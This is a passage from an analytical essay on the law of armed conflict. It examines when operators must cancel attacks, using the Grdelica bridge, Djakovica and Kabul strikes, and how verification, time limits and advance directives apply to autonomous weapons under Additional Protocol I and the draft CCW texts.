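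A German researcher, Ekkehard Wenz, studied the footage and sent the committee a technical report. Wenz argued that the controller had considerably more time than NATO claimed, that the aircraft was probably an F-15E with a separate weapons officer, and that this officer had targeted the train on purpose. The committee thought it irrelevant which crew member had controlled the bomb, since either would have been in a fast aircraft, probably doing several things at once. It concluded that even by Wenz's estimate, the controller had "less than 7 or 8 seconds in all probability" to react.

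The committee also rejected the claim that the controller had aimed at the train. The cross hairs stayed on the bridge, and the train came into view only while the bomb was in flight. The aim point dropped a couple of feet a few seconds before impact, which suggested to the committee that the target was a point on the span. The committee did not see a sufficient basis for investigating the first bomb.

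Someone looking for a moving train could notice it in seven seconds, but someone concentrating on keeping a cross on a bridge would be much less likely to. Whether noticing would have helped depends on the weapon, and accounts of it differ. The committee described the bombs as laser-guided, while an American defence official called the weapon electro-optically guided. Officials in Washington reportedly said that it was an AGM-130, which a crew member can steer by video in the last part of its flight. If so, the controller may have been able to move the aim point for at least some of the seven seconds. The committee accepted that the controller couldn't dump the bomb at the last instant, but didn't examine when it became too late to divert it.

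By the time the second bomb was released, the controller knew about the train. The committee members disagreed about whether releasing that bomb involved an element of recklessness (roughly, knowingly taking an unjustified risk). This mattered because, in their view, the crime of unlawful attack required intention or recklessness, and simple negligence was not enough. They still agreed that the prosecutor should not investigate, and they saw no reason to look into the responsibility of anyone higher up.

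The reasons for that agreement are hard to follow from the report. The committee had set out its criteria beforehand: whether the law was clear enough, whether credible information suggested a crime, and how likely it was that enough evidence could be obtained. It did not explain which of these the second bombing failed to meet. Its overall conclusion on the campaign was that in every case either the law was unclear or an investigation was unlikely to produce enough evidence. But the committee had worked only from documents, without speaking to anyone involved in the bombing, and NATO had answered its questions about particular incidents in general terms. An investigation would have been the obvious way to find out what the controller could see before releasing the second bomb.

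Amnesty International had objected to both bombs a week before the committee's report came out. For the first, it argued that the attacking aircraft or another one could have flown over the area, seen the train and waited for it to cross. For the second, it argued that the pilot knew the train was on the bridge, even if smoke hid its exact position, and that Article 57 required the attack to stop unless destroying the bridge at that particular moment was important enough to justify the likely deaths. NATO had not claimed that it was. (Amnesty quoted the article as requiring cancellation when the problem "becomes clear", which is slightly more demanding than the treaty's "becomes apparent" and so works against its own case.)

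When the committee's report appeared, Amnesty International (2000) said it respected the prosecutor's discretion. It pointed out that the report didn't explain why evidence would be so difficult to gather, and called on NATO states to investigate for themselves.

The committee's view of the first bomb seems reasonable as it applies to the controller. Amnesty's objection to that bomb is about planning, since flying over the line or checking a timetable was mostly for others to arrange. Amnesty has the better argument about the second bomb. At 60 km/h, a train of five 25-metre carriages would clear a 50-metre bridge in a little over ten seconds, so NATO could have delayed the first attack with almost no military disadvantage. After the first bomb the train was stuck, and waiting would have delayed the second attack for hours while rescuers worked. That would have been a military disadvantage,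 and flying back later would have exposed the crew to air defences again. But nobody has shown that NATO weighed those disadvantages against the harm to the passengers. The controller had long enough to circle back and choose a new aim point, so the seven or eight seconds don't explain the second bomb. *Grdelica train bombing*, a set of teaching slides from the Australian Civil-Military Centre, has students consider what could have prevented the bombing, which is a more useful question here than how fast anyone could have reacted.

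Two days later NATO aircraft bombed vehicles near Djakovica in Kosovo and killed 70 to 75 civilians, many of them refugees on tractors. The aircraft were flying at 15,000 feet or higher, and the pilots took the tractors for military vehicles. According to the committee, someone expressed doubt about the convoy at around 12.40, and this time an order followed, at around 13.00, to suspend attacks until someone had verified the target. The committee credited the aircrews with stopping as soon as they suspected that civilians were there, and found that neither they nor their commanders had been reckless enough for criminal charges. The credit for stopping promptly seems generous, because the order came about 20 minutes after the first doubt, and one aircraft was still dropping bombs at around the time of that doubt.

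### The last two minutes in Kabul

In August 2021, an American strike cell based in Qatar targeted the wrong car in a drone strike in Kabul because of confirmation bias. Children were visible in the courtyard before launch, which is more relevant to the duty to stop than the mistake about the car.

The car reached the compound at 4.51 pm and the missile hit it at 4.53 pm, according to US Central Command's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021), a briefing transcript. Savage, Schmitt and colleagues (2022), in *Newly declassified video shows US killing of 10 civilians in drone strike*, worked out more precise times from the drone footage. They inferred the moment of launch from a shudder in one drone's picture. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* adds what the investigating general, Sami Said, told reporters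 about the final seconds before launch. Put together, the sequence was roughly this:

| Time before the explosion | Event |
|---|---|
| 2½ minutes | A blurry, shorter figure stands beside a taller one as the car backs in |
| 70 seconds | A laser range finder briefly appears on the picture |
| 30 seconds | Four adults and two children are visible |
| 21 seconds | The drone probably launches its missile |
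| A few seconds | The CIA warns that civilians, possibly children, are there |

According to the NZ Herald, Said maintained that the child in the earlier footage was "100 per cent not obvious; you have to be looking for it". That is a fair defence of a crew member who was concentrating on the car, but a weaker defence of the procedure, because it implies that someone looking for a child might have seen one. Just Security makes the same objection, arguing that after two decades of air strikes that killed children, the cell should have had trained people watching for them. The NZ Herald notes that if the cell had known a child was there, it would most likely have at least considered a more thorough check.

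McKenzie, who headed Central Command, told reporters that this was "not a rushed strike" and that the cell had been under "extreme time pressure". Both can be true, because the cell had eight hours to study the car but only two minutes to study the courtyard. It chose to fire then because hitting a stopped car seemed safer for bystanders than hitting one in traffic, and because the compound was only about three kilometres from the airport that the cell was trying to protect. At 50 km/h the car would have needed more than three and a half minutes to reach the airport, and it first had to leave the courtyard. The cell therefore had some time for another look, though perhaps not a long one. Hitting the car once it was moving would also have been dangerous, because there were children in the street outside.

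The CIA's warning came after launch. Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand cite three sources for this in *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*, and say it was unclear whether the military had told the intelligence agencies that it was about to fire. Truthout relays a later New York Times report confirming that a CIA drone had seen children, possibly in the car, moments before impact. A crew can sometimes divert a laser-guided missile by moving the laser spot to an empty place. The missile flew for about 21 seconds, so the crew would have had some chance of diverting it if the warning had gone straight to them at launch, but almost none a few seconds before impact.

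The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) is a one-page summary of Said's classified report. Said interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part directly. They had believed the car was an imminent threat. Said found no violation of law, including the law of war. The summary attributes the strike to "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Said also found no criminal negligence, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021), and left decisions on accountability to the chain of command. General Chris Donahue, the ground force commander at the airport, had approved the launch, Janes reports. Nobody was disciplined, according to The National Interest's *Pentagon Releases Video of Kabul Air Strike That Killed Ten Civilians*.

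Stars and Stripes (2021) quotes Said as saying that it would be inappropriate to ignore the stress on the force. A bombing at the airport had killed 13 American service members three days before the strike. The rules for this strike also required only "reasonable certainty", a lower standard than the "near certainty" that applied to many others. These are good reasons not to treat the crew as criminals, but they mainly explain why people believed in the threat. According to the summary, the cell was wrong about who was in the target area, but the summary doesn't explain how Said applied the duty to cancel to the children who were visible before launch. Outsiders can't check how he applied it because the full report is classified.

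Said recommended changes to this part of the process that don't depend on operators reacting faster: safeguards against confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a strike, and a review of how crews check for civilians beforehand.

### Whether bad luck excuses the operator

According to Devitt, people have traditionally judged this kind of harm by the competence of whoever fired. If that person acted as well as their ability and knowledge allowed, and something unforeseen intervened, the result was terrible but not immoral. If two equally careful operators fire at two equally empty streets and a child runs into only one of them, it seems unfair to call one operator a criminal when the only difference between them was the child. The law is largely consistent with this view, because proportionality depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand.

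Whether an event was foreseeable depends on how it is described. Nobody in the aircraft could have predicted that this particular train would reach the Grdelica bridge at 11.40, but anyone could have predicted that trains use a railway bridge in the middle of the day. Similarly, relatives said that children in Kabul had run out to greet the driver when he came home, as children do in many family courtyards. In the arrival model, if the chance that someone will walk in is 95%, the operator can expect an arrival without knowing when it will happen. An operator who knew the rate and chose a 30-minute flight without an abort option took a risk that they could have calculated.

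The excuse also ends once the event becomes visible. The train was bad luck for the person controlling the first bomb, but they knew about it when they released the second.

Foreseeability also differs from person to person. A weapons officer with a five-inch screen may have had no way to learn when trains were due, while the people who planned the attack had days to find out. If the blame passes to the planners, the event wasn't simply bad luck. Investigators who look only at the operator, and find no fault, may wrongly conclude that nobody was to blame.

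A novice archer whose bad shot hits the target because of a lucky gust is still a bad archer. Similarly, an operator who fires on a street without looking is as careless if the street happens to be empty as if the shot hits a child, but when the street is empty, usually nobody investigates. A force that wants operators to keep watching after launch would therefore have to review some of the attacks that went well.

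### Weapons that can abort by themselves

Devitt also considers a weapon that could call off its own attack if a child walked into the targeted building, or steer to the corner where it would do the least harm. A machine might do this faster than a person could think. In the arrival model, moving the last abort point from 10 to 2 seconds before impact would cut the uncontrollable risk from 1.7% to 0.3%, but no human operator could react in time to abort that late.

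In the model, the risk rises if the operator of such a weapon stops watching. On the 30-minute flight, an operator who missed one arrival in ten left a risk of 27%. Suppose that the weapon can also detect arrivals, missing one in five, and can abort until 10 seconds before impact. If their mistakes are independent, the operator and the weapon together miss one arrival in fifty, and the risk falls to about 7%. If the operator leaves the watching to the weapon, the risk is 46%, which is higher than with the operator alone. The mistakes probably wouldn't be fully independent, since smoke or darkness would hide people from both, so the weapon's detection would reduce the risk by less than this.

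The stronger argument is that self-aborting weapons would increase the precautions the law requires. The Yugoslavia committee wrote that commanders must direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify targets properly. As better means become available, more precautions become feasible, and choosing an ordinary bomb for a busy railway bridge becomes harder to defend. But the committee also quoted the British military lawyer A.P.V. Rogers, who held that a commander choosing weapons may consider stocks, likely future needs, timing and the risk to their own forces. An army with two hundred self-aborting missiles wouldn't have to use one on every isolated bunker, but it should probably save some for targets on city streets.

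Most of that wider duty would fall on commanders and designers, who choose the weapons and decide what makes them abort. The operator would have to know what the abort function can and can't detect. One that works for people standing in the open might miss a family inside a parked car. A camera might also record a child without the software or a person reacting. It would be odd to say the child's presence was apparent to anyone at the time, but a force that fitted the camera would have trouble explaining why the weapon didn't respond to the child.

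Devitt expects people to demand that an autonomous weapon be many times more competent than a human in the same conditions, because a single fault could recur in hundreds or thousands of copies. Aborting too often also causes problems. If one attack in five ends in a false alarm, a force needs 25% more weapons for the same number of hits, and each aborted weapon has to come down somewhere. An enemy could also cause false alarms deliberately. In another of Devitt's examples, an enemy feeds a tank crew false data showing civilians in front of a military building so that the crew will hold fire. There happen to be real civilians there, so the crew would be right to hold fire even though its data is fake. If such tricks became common, operators would be tempted to switch off the abort function, and anyone who did would have to justify it if the next alarm would have been real.

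## Weapons that find their target after the human has decided

In Kabul and at the Grdelica bridge, somebody had chosen a particular car or bridge before the launch, and the scene then changed. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon chooses only a type of target, an area and a period, and the weapon attacks whatever fits the type within those limits.

### What the operator approves

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that an autonomous weapon reacts to a "target profile", a general description such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a kind of vehicle. The user does not know what will match the profile, or exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

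In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), former State Department lawyer Charles Trumbull gives the example of a weapon that loiters for 24 hours over 100 square miles, looking for enemy tanks. If it finds a tank in an open field where fighting is under way, there are probably no civilians nearby, but if the tank is driving through a town, there may be many. The operator who launches the weapon approves both possible strikes without knowing which will happen.

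Tighter limits on area and time reduce this uncertainty quickly. Searching 100 square miles for 24 hours amounts to 2,400 square-mile-hours, compared with five for searching five square miles for one hour. But tighter limits also make the weapon much less likely to find a tank, so a commander has a military reason to set them wide.

Lawyers disagree about when an attack of this kind begins. The ICRC holds that it begins at activation, because that is the last point when a person can assess it, and compares activation to laying a mine. Others hold that it begins when the weapon selects something to strike. Suppose the weapon is still searching when a commander learns that refugees are entering the search area. On the ICRC's view, an attack is already under way, so the duty to cancel clearly applies. On the other view, the commander would still have the general duty of constant care, but a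 lawyer would have more room to argue about what it required.

### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

Most of the so-called autonomous drones in Ukraine do not raise this problem, because the pilot has picked the target. Jamming often cuts the pilot's link in the last few hundred metres, so manufacturers add software that takes over once the pilot has marked a vehicle on the screen. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper for the think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar (2025) estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The operator does not know the target at takeoff but does when handing over control. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes systems that are autonomous only in navigating or in locking on to a target that a person has already defined.

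In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, launched 117 drones from trucks deep inside Russia against bombers parked at air bases. According to the SBU, some drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route under AI control and detonated on reaching their assigned targets. The planners had chosen the bases and the aircraft long before, but the operators of the drones that lost their signal could not know whether a mechanic was standing under the wing at the moment of detonation.

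There is less evidence about drones that choose their own targets. In 2023 David Hambling reported in New Scientist that the Saker Scout, a drone from the Ukrainian company Saker, could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment and had carried out attacks without human oversight on a small scale. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence published an analysis of the V2U, a Russian drone that it said could search for and select targets by itself. In attacks like these, the operator would know at launch roughly where the drone would look and what it would look for, but not which vehicle it would hit.

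Neither account is strong evidence of how often this happens. Saker had a product to sell, and Ukraine's intelligence service was describing an enemy's weapon. Taking a drone apart can reveal what its computer can do, but not which mode its operator selected or how large an area they set. There is similar doubt about the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that a United Nations panel said had hunted retreating forces in Libya in 2020. Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that even if the panel was right, its account does not establish how much of the target selection the drones did on board.

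An investigator would want the launch settings: the list of target types, the boundary of the search area, the time the drone had to stop searching, and what it would do if the link failed. Without them, it is very hard to judge whether the operator decided carefully.

### How long an assessment stays valid

No treaty specifies how long an assessment made at activation remains valid. The ICRC says users must ensure that every possible strike will be lawful throughout the weapon's area and period of operation, allowing for all relevant changes they could reasonably foresee. How long they can do that depends mainly on the type of target.

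A tank, a warship or a military radar is a military objective by its nature, and will normally still be one tomorrow. A civilian bus carrying soldiers is a military objective only because of its use, and may be taking civilians home an hour later. If such buses return to civilian use after four hours on average, at a constant rate, about 78% are still in military use after one hour and only about one in 400 after a day. A soldier can surrender or be wounded within seconds, so an assessment of a person may be out of date before the weapon completes even a short flight.

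The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict all others to objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks. This solves only part of the problem. A tank that drives into a crowded market is still a military objective, but the operator's estimate of civilian harm at activation is no longer accurate.

The mixture of objects in the area can change as well. Trumbull imagines a weapon that dives on the first armoured vehicle it recognises. In tests it recognises 99% of armoured vehicles but also mistakes one school bus in ten for one. If it sees *a* armoured vehicles and *b* buses an hour, the chance that its strike hits a bus is:

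0.1*b* ÷ (0.99*a* + 0.1*b*)

| Buses seen for each armoured vehicle | Chance that the strike hits a bus |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 100 | 91% |
| Any number, after the armoured vehicles have left | 100% |

The weapon is equally accurate in every row. If an armoured column leaves six hours into a 24-hour search, the weapon cannot hit it in the remaining 18 hours, but it can still hit a bus. An operator who checked the test results and the latest intelligence at launch could have been right about both and still set too long a search period.

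Trumbull suggests flying the weapon at night, when children are unlikely to be on the buses, keeping it at least 500 feet from schools, and using a smaller warhead where civilians may be close to a real target. These precautions are sensible, but flying at night works only if the search ends before the morning school run. A weapon launched at ten in the evening for 24 hours would still be searching then. School runs are entirely foreseeable, so an operator who forgot about them would have little excuse.

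Other changes are harder to foresee. A ceasefire might begin during the ninth hour, or a town might evacuate along a road that had been empty for weeks. An operator with a working link to the weapon can respond, but without one the only protection is to have chosen an operating period short enough that such events were unlikely.

### Sari's four elements

Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues that part of the legal assessment cannot take place at activation, however careful the operator is. The argument concerns the duty in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to do everything feasible to verify that "the objectives to be attacked" are military ones. Sari divides this duty into four elements:

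1. **Gathering information** about the possible target and its circumstances.
2. **Assessing reliability**, which means judging how far to trust that information.
3. **Legal characterisation**, which means deciding whether something of this kind, in these circumstances, is a lawful target.
4. **Singling out the target**, which means confirming that the thing about to be hit is the thing that the first three steps were about.

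Sari then argues that the duty applies to a particular person or object. Knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives doesn't establish whether the shape in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. Sari relies on the treaty's wording and on court decisions. In the Dragomir Milošević case, for example, the appeals judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia refused to accept that the character of a zone made attacks there lawful, and required a case-by-case assessment.

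When an operator activates a weapon that will select its own target, no particular object has been selected yet. The fourth element therefore cannot be applied, and the first two are incomplete because the weapon has not yet collected and matched its sensor data. Verification therefore continues after activation, and the weapon performs some of it.

Under NATO's targeting procedure, staff may study a target for weeks and lawyers may approve it, but the crew must still positively identify it just before firing. The lawyers' approval does not prove that the crew has found the right building. With an autonomous weapon, the machine makes that last identification.

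Sari applies the argument to two configurations based on real Israeli weapons. The first is based on the Harpy, a drone that flies to an area, circles for up to about two and a half hours and dives on enemy radars. It compares the signals it receives with a library of known air-defence radars, and aborts if the radar switches off. The second is based on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that learns from images what a type of target looks like. A pilot normally assigns a target to each bomb, but Sari considers a use in which the weapon searches an area for both mobile air defences and self-propelled guns, ranks what it finds and picks its own target.

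| Element | Harpy type | SPICE-250 type, in the freer use |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the signal library; the weapon listens for signals | People define the target types; the weapon searches with a camera |
| Assessing reliability | People set the required certainty; the weapon tests the match | The same, but the match depends on learned visual features |
| Legal characterisation | People, before launch | People, before launch, unless the weapon adjusts its own profiles |
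| Singling out the target | The weapon | The weapon, which also ranks targets and tracks the one it chose |

The Harpy plays a modest part in identifying its target because the signal it detects nearly matches the legal category. Something that emits the signal of a hostile air-defence radar very probably is one. The bomb relies on visual features that self-propelled guns tend to have, but a crane or a tracked digger might share some of them. It also has to keep following the right vehicle until it strikes. If the bomb can change its own target profiles as it learns, the operator's legal decision may cover things the operator never considered.

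Even the Harpy's simple match leaves out the surroundings, because a radar signal doesn't show whether the radar stands in a desert or beside a block of flats. Sari argues that nobody can properly assess proportionality until there is a specific target, because both the military advantage and the civilian harm depend on which target it is and where it is. For a weapon that chooses its own target, that assessment also has to come after activation.

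That leaves three options. The weapon can send its data back to a person who makes the assessment, which takes time and needs a link. It can make the assessment itself, which Sari accepts is beyond current AI because proportionality calls for value judgments in context. Or it can abort the attack whenever it detects anything civilian nearby, so that no assessment is needed. The third option is the least technically demanding, but it would make the weapon nearly useless in a town, where some civilian object is almost always within range of the blast.

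### Whether earlier decisions can be enough

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, both military lawyers by background, took a more permissive view in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013). They argued that the law does not require a person to approve each engagement, because people can make the legally required judgments earlier. People decide what the weapon may attack and how certain the identification must be, and a commander decides to launch it in a particular place. People can also set in advance how much civilian harm would be acceptable for a given kind of target. The weapon's own sensors may be good enough to verify the target, but if they are not, the attacker must use other sensors where feasible.

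This argument is persuasive for a radar in the desert, but less so for a value set in advance on civilian harm, because the worth of destroying a tank changes with the battle. Destroying a tank that is about to break through a defensive line may be worth far more than destroying the same tank in a repair yard a day later. Schmitt and Thurnher's approach works best when the period is short or somebody can update the values during the mission.

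Sari is closer to the other two than the argument about activation suggests. All three accept that a machine can do some of the checking. They disagree about whether the machine only carries out a judgment that people have already made or supplies a missing part of that judgment. If it supplies a missing part, then whether the attacker did everything feasible depends partly on the quality of the machine's final check, and a commander can't defend a strike just by producing a careful memo from the day before.

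The ICRC shares Schmitt and Thurnher's view of the timing but reaches much stricter conclusions. It holds that only humans may determine whether an attack is lawful and that they can only do so before activation, so tight limits are necessary. Sari thinks this position is self-defeating, because if only humans may complete the verification and they cannot complete it before the weapon finds its target, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, which the ICRC does not claim.

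The ICRC can reply that if everything that could trigger the weapon is a lawful target, it makes no difference which one does. Sari's dilemma doesn't seem to account for this. Suppose a navy has closed a small stretch of sea, confirmed that the only vessels in it are enemy warships and activated a weapon there for 20 minutes. Nobody has singled out a ship, but the assessment covers each of them. The Milošević decision doesn't clearly rule this out, because the zones in that case were parts of a city full of civilians.

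The reply fails if something else can enter the area, or if the weapon can mistake a rock for a ship. Then somebody or something has to examine the particular object, as Sari argues. So the ICRC's position is defensible in roughly the conditions to which it wants to limit these weapons: few types of target, a small area, a short time and no civilians. Outside those conditions, Sari better describes what verification involves.

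The weapon's own check still might not be good enough there. Sari would allow a machine to do all four elements if it can meet the required level of certainty and if the military disadvantage of involving a person would outweigh the added protection. Commanders will be tempted to conclude that it would. When a weapon has been circling for two hours, there is usually time for a person to look at its camera picture for five seconds before it dives, and ARI proposes five seconds as a legal minimum. Jamming, or a radar that is about to switch off, might be a good reason to skip the human check. The weapon's speed alone is a weak reason. The ICRC similarly says that the law may require an attacker to use another available weapon if that one would have let a person intervene.

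### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), Kate Devitt, whose example of an archer illustrated the loss of control after a shot, proposes a way to make such earlier decisions more carefully. The proposal is modelled on the advance care directive, in which a patient states which treatments they would accept if they later became unable to decide. In an "advance control directive", the people who command an autonomous weapon state beforehand what it may do in situations that will unfold too fast, or too slowly, for a person to follow.

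Simulation can help them write it by slowing events down or speeding them up. A 40-second missile raid takes nearly seven minutes to watch at a tenth of its real speed, which leaves time to pause and discuss a single missile. The full mission of a weapon that waits on the seabed for 30 days takes 43 minutes at a thousand times real speed. A person watching at that speed might notice that a ferry crosses every Tuesday, which somebody on an eight-hour shift could easily miss.

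This is an improvement on giving an operator nine seconds to think, and it would also leave a useful record. If the directive covered a mistaken strike, investigators could see who had accepted that risk and what they knew, and the person who later pressed the activation button would not have to answer for the strike alone. The record could equally count against the people who wrote it, if it showed that they had watched the ferry cross and written nothing about it.

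The medical comparison has a serious weakness, though. A patient accepts risks to their own body, while a commander who signs a control directive accepts risks mostly on behalf of other people, including civilians who have not consented. The directive can therefore show that the commander decided deliberately, but it can't make an unlawful strike lawful the way a patient's consent can make surgery lawful.

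People who write a weapon's instructions in advance cannot agree to an event that nobody imagined. A simulation contains only the ferries, refugees and ceasefires that somebody put into it. Medicine deals with this partly by letting patients name someone to decide when an advance directive gives no answer. The military equivalent would be an officer whom the weapon can contact, but many of these weapons exist because contact may be impossible.

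The directive then needs a default for situations it does not cover. A drone hunting tanks should nearly always break off, since this usually means only one missed tank. The choice is harder for a ship's defences, because holding fire against something unfamiliar may get the crew killed. A default of "if in doubt, stop" also depends on the weapon detecting that a situation is outside the directive, so it will not stop a system that mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle.

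A control directive also goes out of date, like any other assessment. A commander should be able to withdraw it, just as a patient can usually change their mind while still able to decide. Each directive should be dated and list the facts it depends on, such as the absence of civilian shipping. When one of those facts changes, the permission should end, even if the weapon still has fuel.

### Limits on time

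The 2023 version of the American directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (3000.09) requires autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a timeframe and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If a weapon can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator before continuing. The original 2012 version had a similar rule for time but did not mention the area.

The clause protects against a weapon that strays from its intended area or searches for longer than intended, but it does little to limit what the commander can intend. If the commander wants a weapon to search for a week, one that searches for a week complies. The clause works mainly as a requirement on the machine, since designers and testers must demonstrate that the weapon meets it before the weapon enters service. Other rules, including the duty to use appropriate care, have to stop the commander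 from choosing an unreasonably long search.

Sari's paper, still in preparation in August 2026, cites the 2023 version. The president ordered an update in June 2026, so an operator or lawyer relying on the clause now would need to check whether the update has changed it.

The ICRC would limit how long these weapons operate, the area they cover, the number of strikes and the types of target. It also wants a person to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time, as far as feasible. Where that is not feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or disable itself. The ICRC adds that a self-deactivation feature does not replace other precautions, which is right, since the weapon could still strike a civilian bus before it deactivates.

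The ICRC gives no number of hours. A single number for all weapons would make little sense, because an hour is very long over a city and short in the open ocean. But states have agreed on numbers for narrower classes of weapon. The ICRC cites the rules on mines as a precedent, and some of those are quite exact:

| Rule | Limit on time | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Hague Convention on submarine mines, 1907 | Unanchored contact mines must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control | Binding on the parties |
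| Amended mines protocol, 1996 | At least 90% of anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days | Binding on the parties |
| US directive, 2023 version | The period that the commander and operator intend | Binding within the US Department of Defense |
| ICRC proposal | A limited period, to suit the weapon and its use | None |

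The 1907 rule is the most interesting of these because its time limit starts when the person loses control. A modern version might let a drone search for three hours while its operator can still call it off, but for only ten minutes after the link fails. The permitted time would then depend on whether someone could still correct a mistake. Armed forces that expect heavy jamming would resist such a rule, because an enemy could shorten every search by jamming the link. Their objection would have merit, since jamming is one of the main reasons for building these weapons.

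In Geneva, the UN Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (GGE on LAWS), which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), has spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement. In its December 2025 draft, the *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), the group asked states to ensure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects, for example by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Sari writes that under the June 2026 draft, human judgment and control does not mean constant direct control, but complains that the draft did not specify which tasks a person may hand over to the machine.

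By July the drafters had removed an earlier restriction to military objectives by nature. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked for the restriction to be restored, using the example of a bus that returns to civilian use before the strike. Removing the restriction could affect operators more than the wording on duration. Without it, an operator could send a weapon after trucks that soldiers are using today, and the assessment of the trucks might be out of date before the weapon arrived. The ICRC still wanted states to keep the rest of the July draft, including its detailed measures for human control and its ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires.

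The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting, according to a United Nations transcript. The states did not all understand the text in the same way. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards. On that reading, the text would give an operator's lawyer very little beyond what the existing rules on precautions already provide.

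The review conference that November extended the experts' work to 2028 without deciding whether the result will be binding. JURIST reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support or are open to negotiating a binding instrument, but the convention works by consensus, so a few opponents were able to block treaty negotiations.

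## How the law judges a decision made in seconds

No treaty sets a minimum time for deciding on an attack, so a court judging a hurried operator would have to rely on general rules. It would mainly consider what a reasonable person in the operator's position would have done with the information available at the time. This standard protects operators from being judged in hindsight, but it is harder to apply to someone who had eight seconds to decide because it goes back to the trial of a general who had weeks.

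### From Rendulic to the reasonable operator

In the autumn of 1944, the German general Lothar Rendulic was retreating from Finland into northern Norway, pursued by Soviet troops. His army removed the population of the province of Finnmark and destroyed its houses, bridges, roads and ports to keep them out of Soviet hands. The Soviets did not follow as far as he had expected, so the destruction turned out to be unnecessary. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg still acquitted him on the charge concerning this destruction.

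The judges wrote that they had to consider the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time" (United Nations War Crimes Commission, *The Hostages Trial*, 1949). Rendulic did not know how strong the Soviets were or what they intended. The cold and the short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible, and Soviet ships could have landed troops behind him. The judges held that on those facts he could honestly conclude that the destruction was urgently necessary, and that being wrong about it was not a crime.

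Lawyers now call this the Rendulic rule. The judgment leaves it unclear whether an honest belief is enough or must also be reasonable. *Honest Errors?* (Hayashi and Lingaas, 2023), a collection of studies by historians and lawyers, concludes that it must be both. An operator who fires at an airliner in the sincere but careless belief that it is a missile would meet the standard only if honesty were enough. The studies also cast doubt on Rendulic's acquittal. He did see some danger, but the timing and scale of the destruction did not match how that danger developed.

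The rule helps operators because it excuses them for not knowing what nobody could have found out in time. But it is awkward to apply to them, because the judges expected Rendulic to have considered "all the factors and existing possibilities", which nobody can do in eight seconds. A court would presumably expect an operator to consider only what a trained person can take in during that time.

### Information the operator could have had

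When states joined Additional Protocol I, several of them declared how they would judge decisions about attacks. The Dutch government's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a page in its treaty database, reproduces the declarations. They all reject hindsight, but they differ on which information counts and whose decisions they cover:

| State | Information that counts | Whose decisions |
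|---|---|---|
| Austria | What was "actually available" at the time | A military commander's |
| Australia | What was available at the time, from all sources | Those of anyone planning, deciding on or executing an attack |
| Canada | What was "reasonably available" at the time, and nothing that came to light later | Those of anyone planning, deciding on or executing an attack |
| Belgium | What was available and feasible to obtain | A military commander's |

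Suppose one click would have opened a map showing a clinic beside the target, and the operator didn't click. Under Belgium's wording, the map counts if there was time to open it. It probably counts under Canada's too. Under Austria's, the defence could argue that information on an unopened map was not actually available, and the prosecution could reply that it was available but the operator didn't read it. If the operator had eight minutes to decide, the argument would hardly matter, because any reasonable operator would have opened the map.

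Algeria and Austria apply the same approach to the Protocol's articles on war crimes, so for them it governs criminal guilt as well as the duty to take precautions. These declarations do not bind international courts, but they are good evidence of how states understand the treaty.

The United States, which has not joined the Protocol, takes a similar position in its Law of War Manual. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* explains that since 2023 the manual has instructed decision-makers to presume that a person or object is protected unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective. Earlier versions warned that such a presumption might encourage fighters to hide among civilians. The Pentagon's general counsel, Caroline Krass, wrote in the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) that the change still allows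 timely decisions based on good-faith assessments.

The presumption leaves open whether a software label is enough to overcome it. A label from a well-tested system is probably enough when the vehicle is in open desert near the front. If the operator knows that the software tends to confuse ambulances with army trucks, the label is weak evidence, and the operator may need to check another source quickly.

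### What a lack of time can excuse

A lack of time can excuse an operator for skipping a check that would have taken too long, such as a 30-second radio call when a missile will arrive in eight seconds. But the excuse applies only if the operator had to decide within that time. Declining to approve an attack takes no longer than approving it, and the Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. An operator who was unsure therefore needs a reason for firing at once instead of looking for longer.

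A destroyer crew under missile attack has an obvious reason, but someone approving an attack on a parked lorry usually does not.

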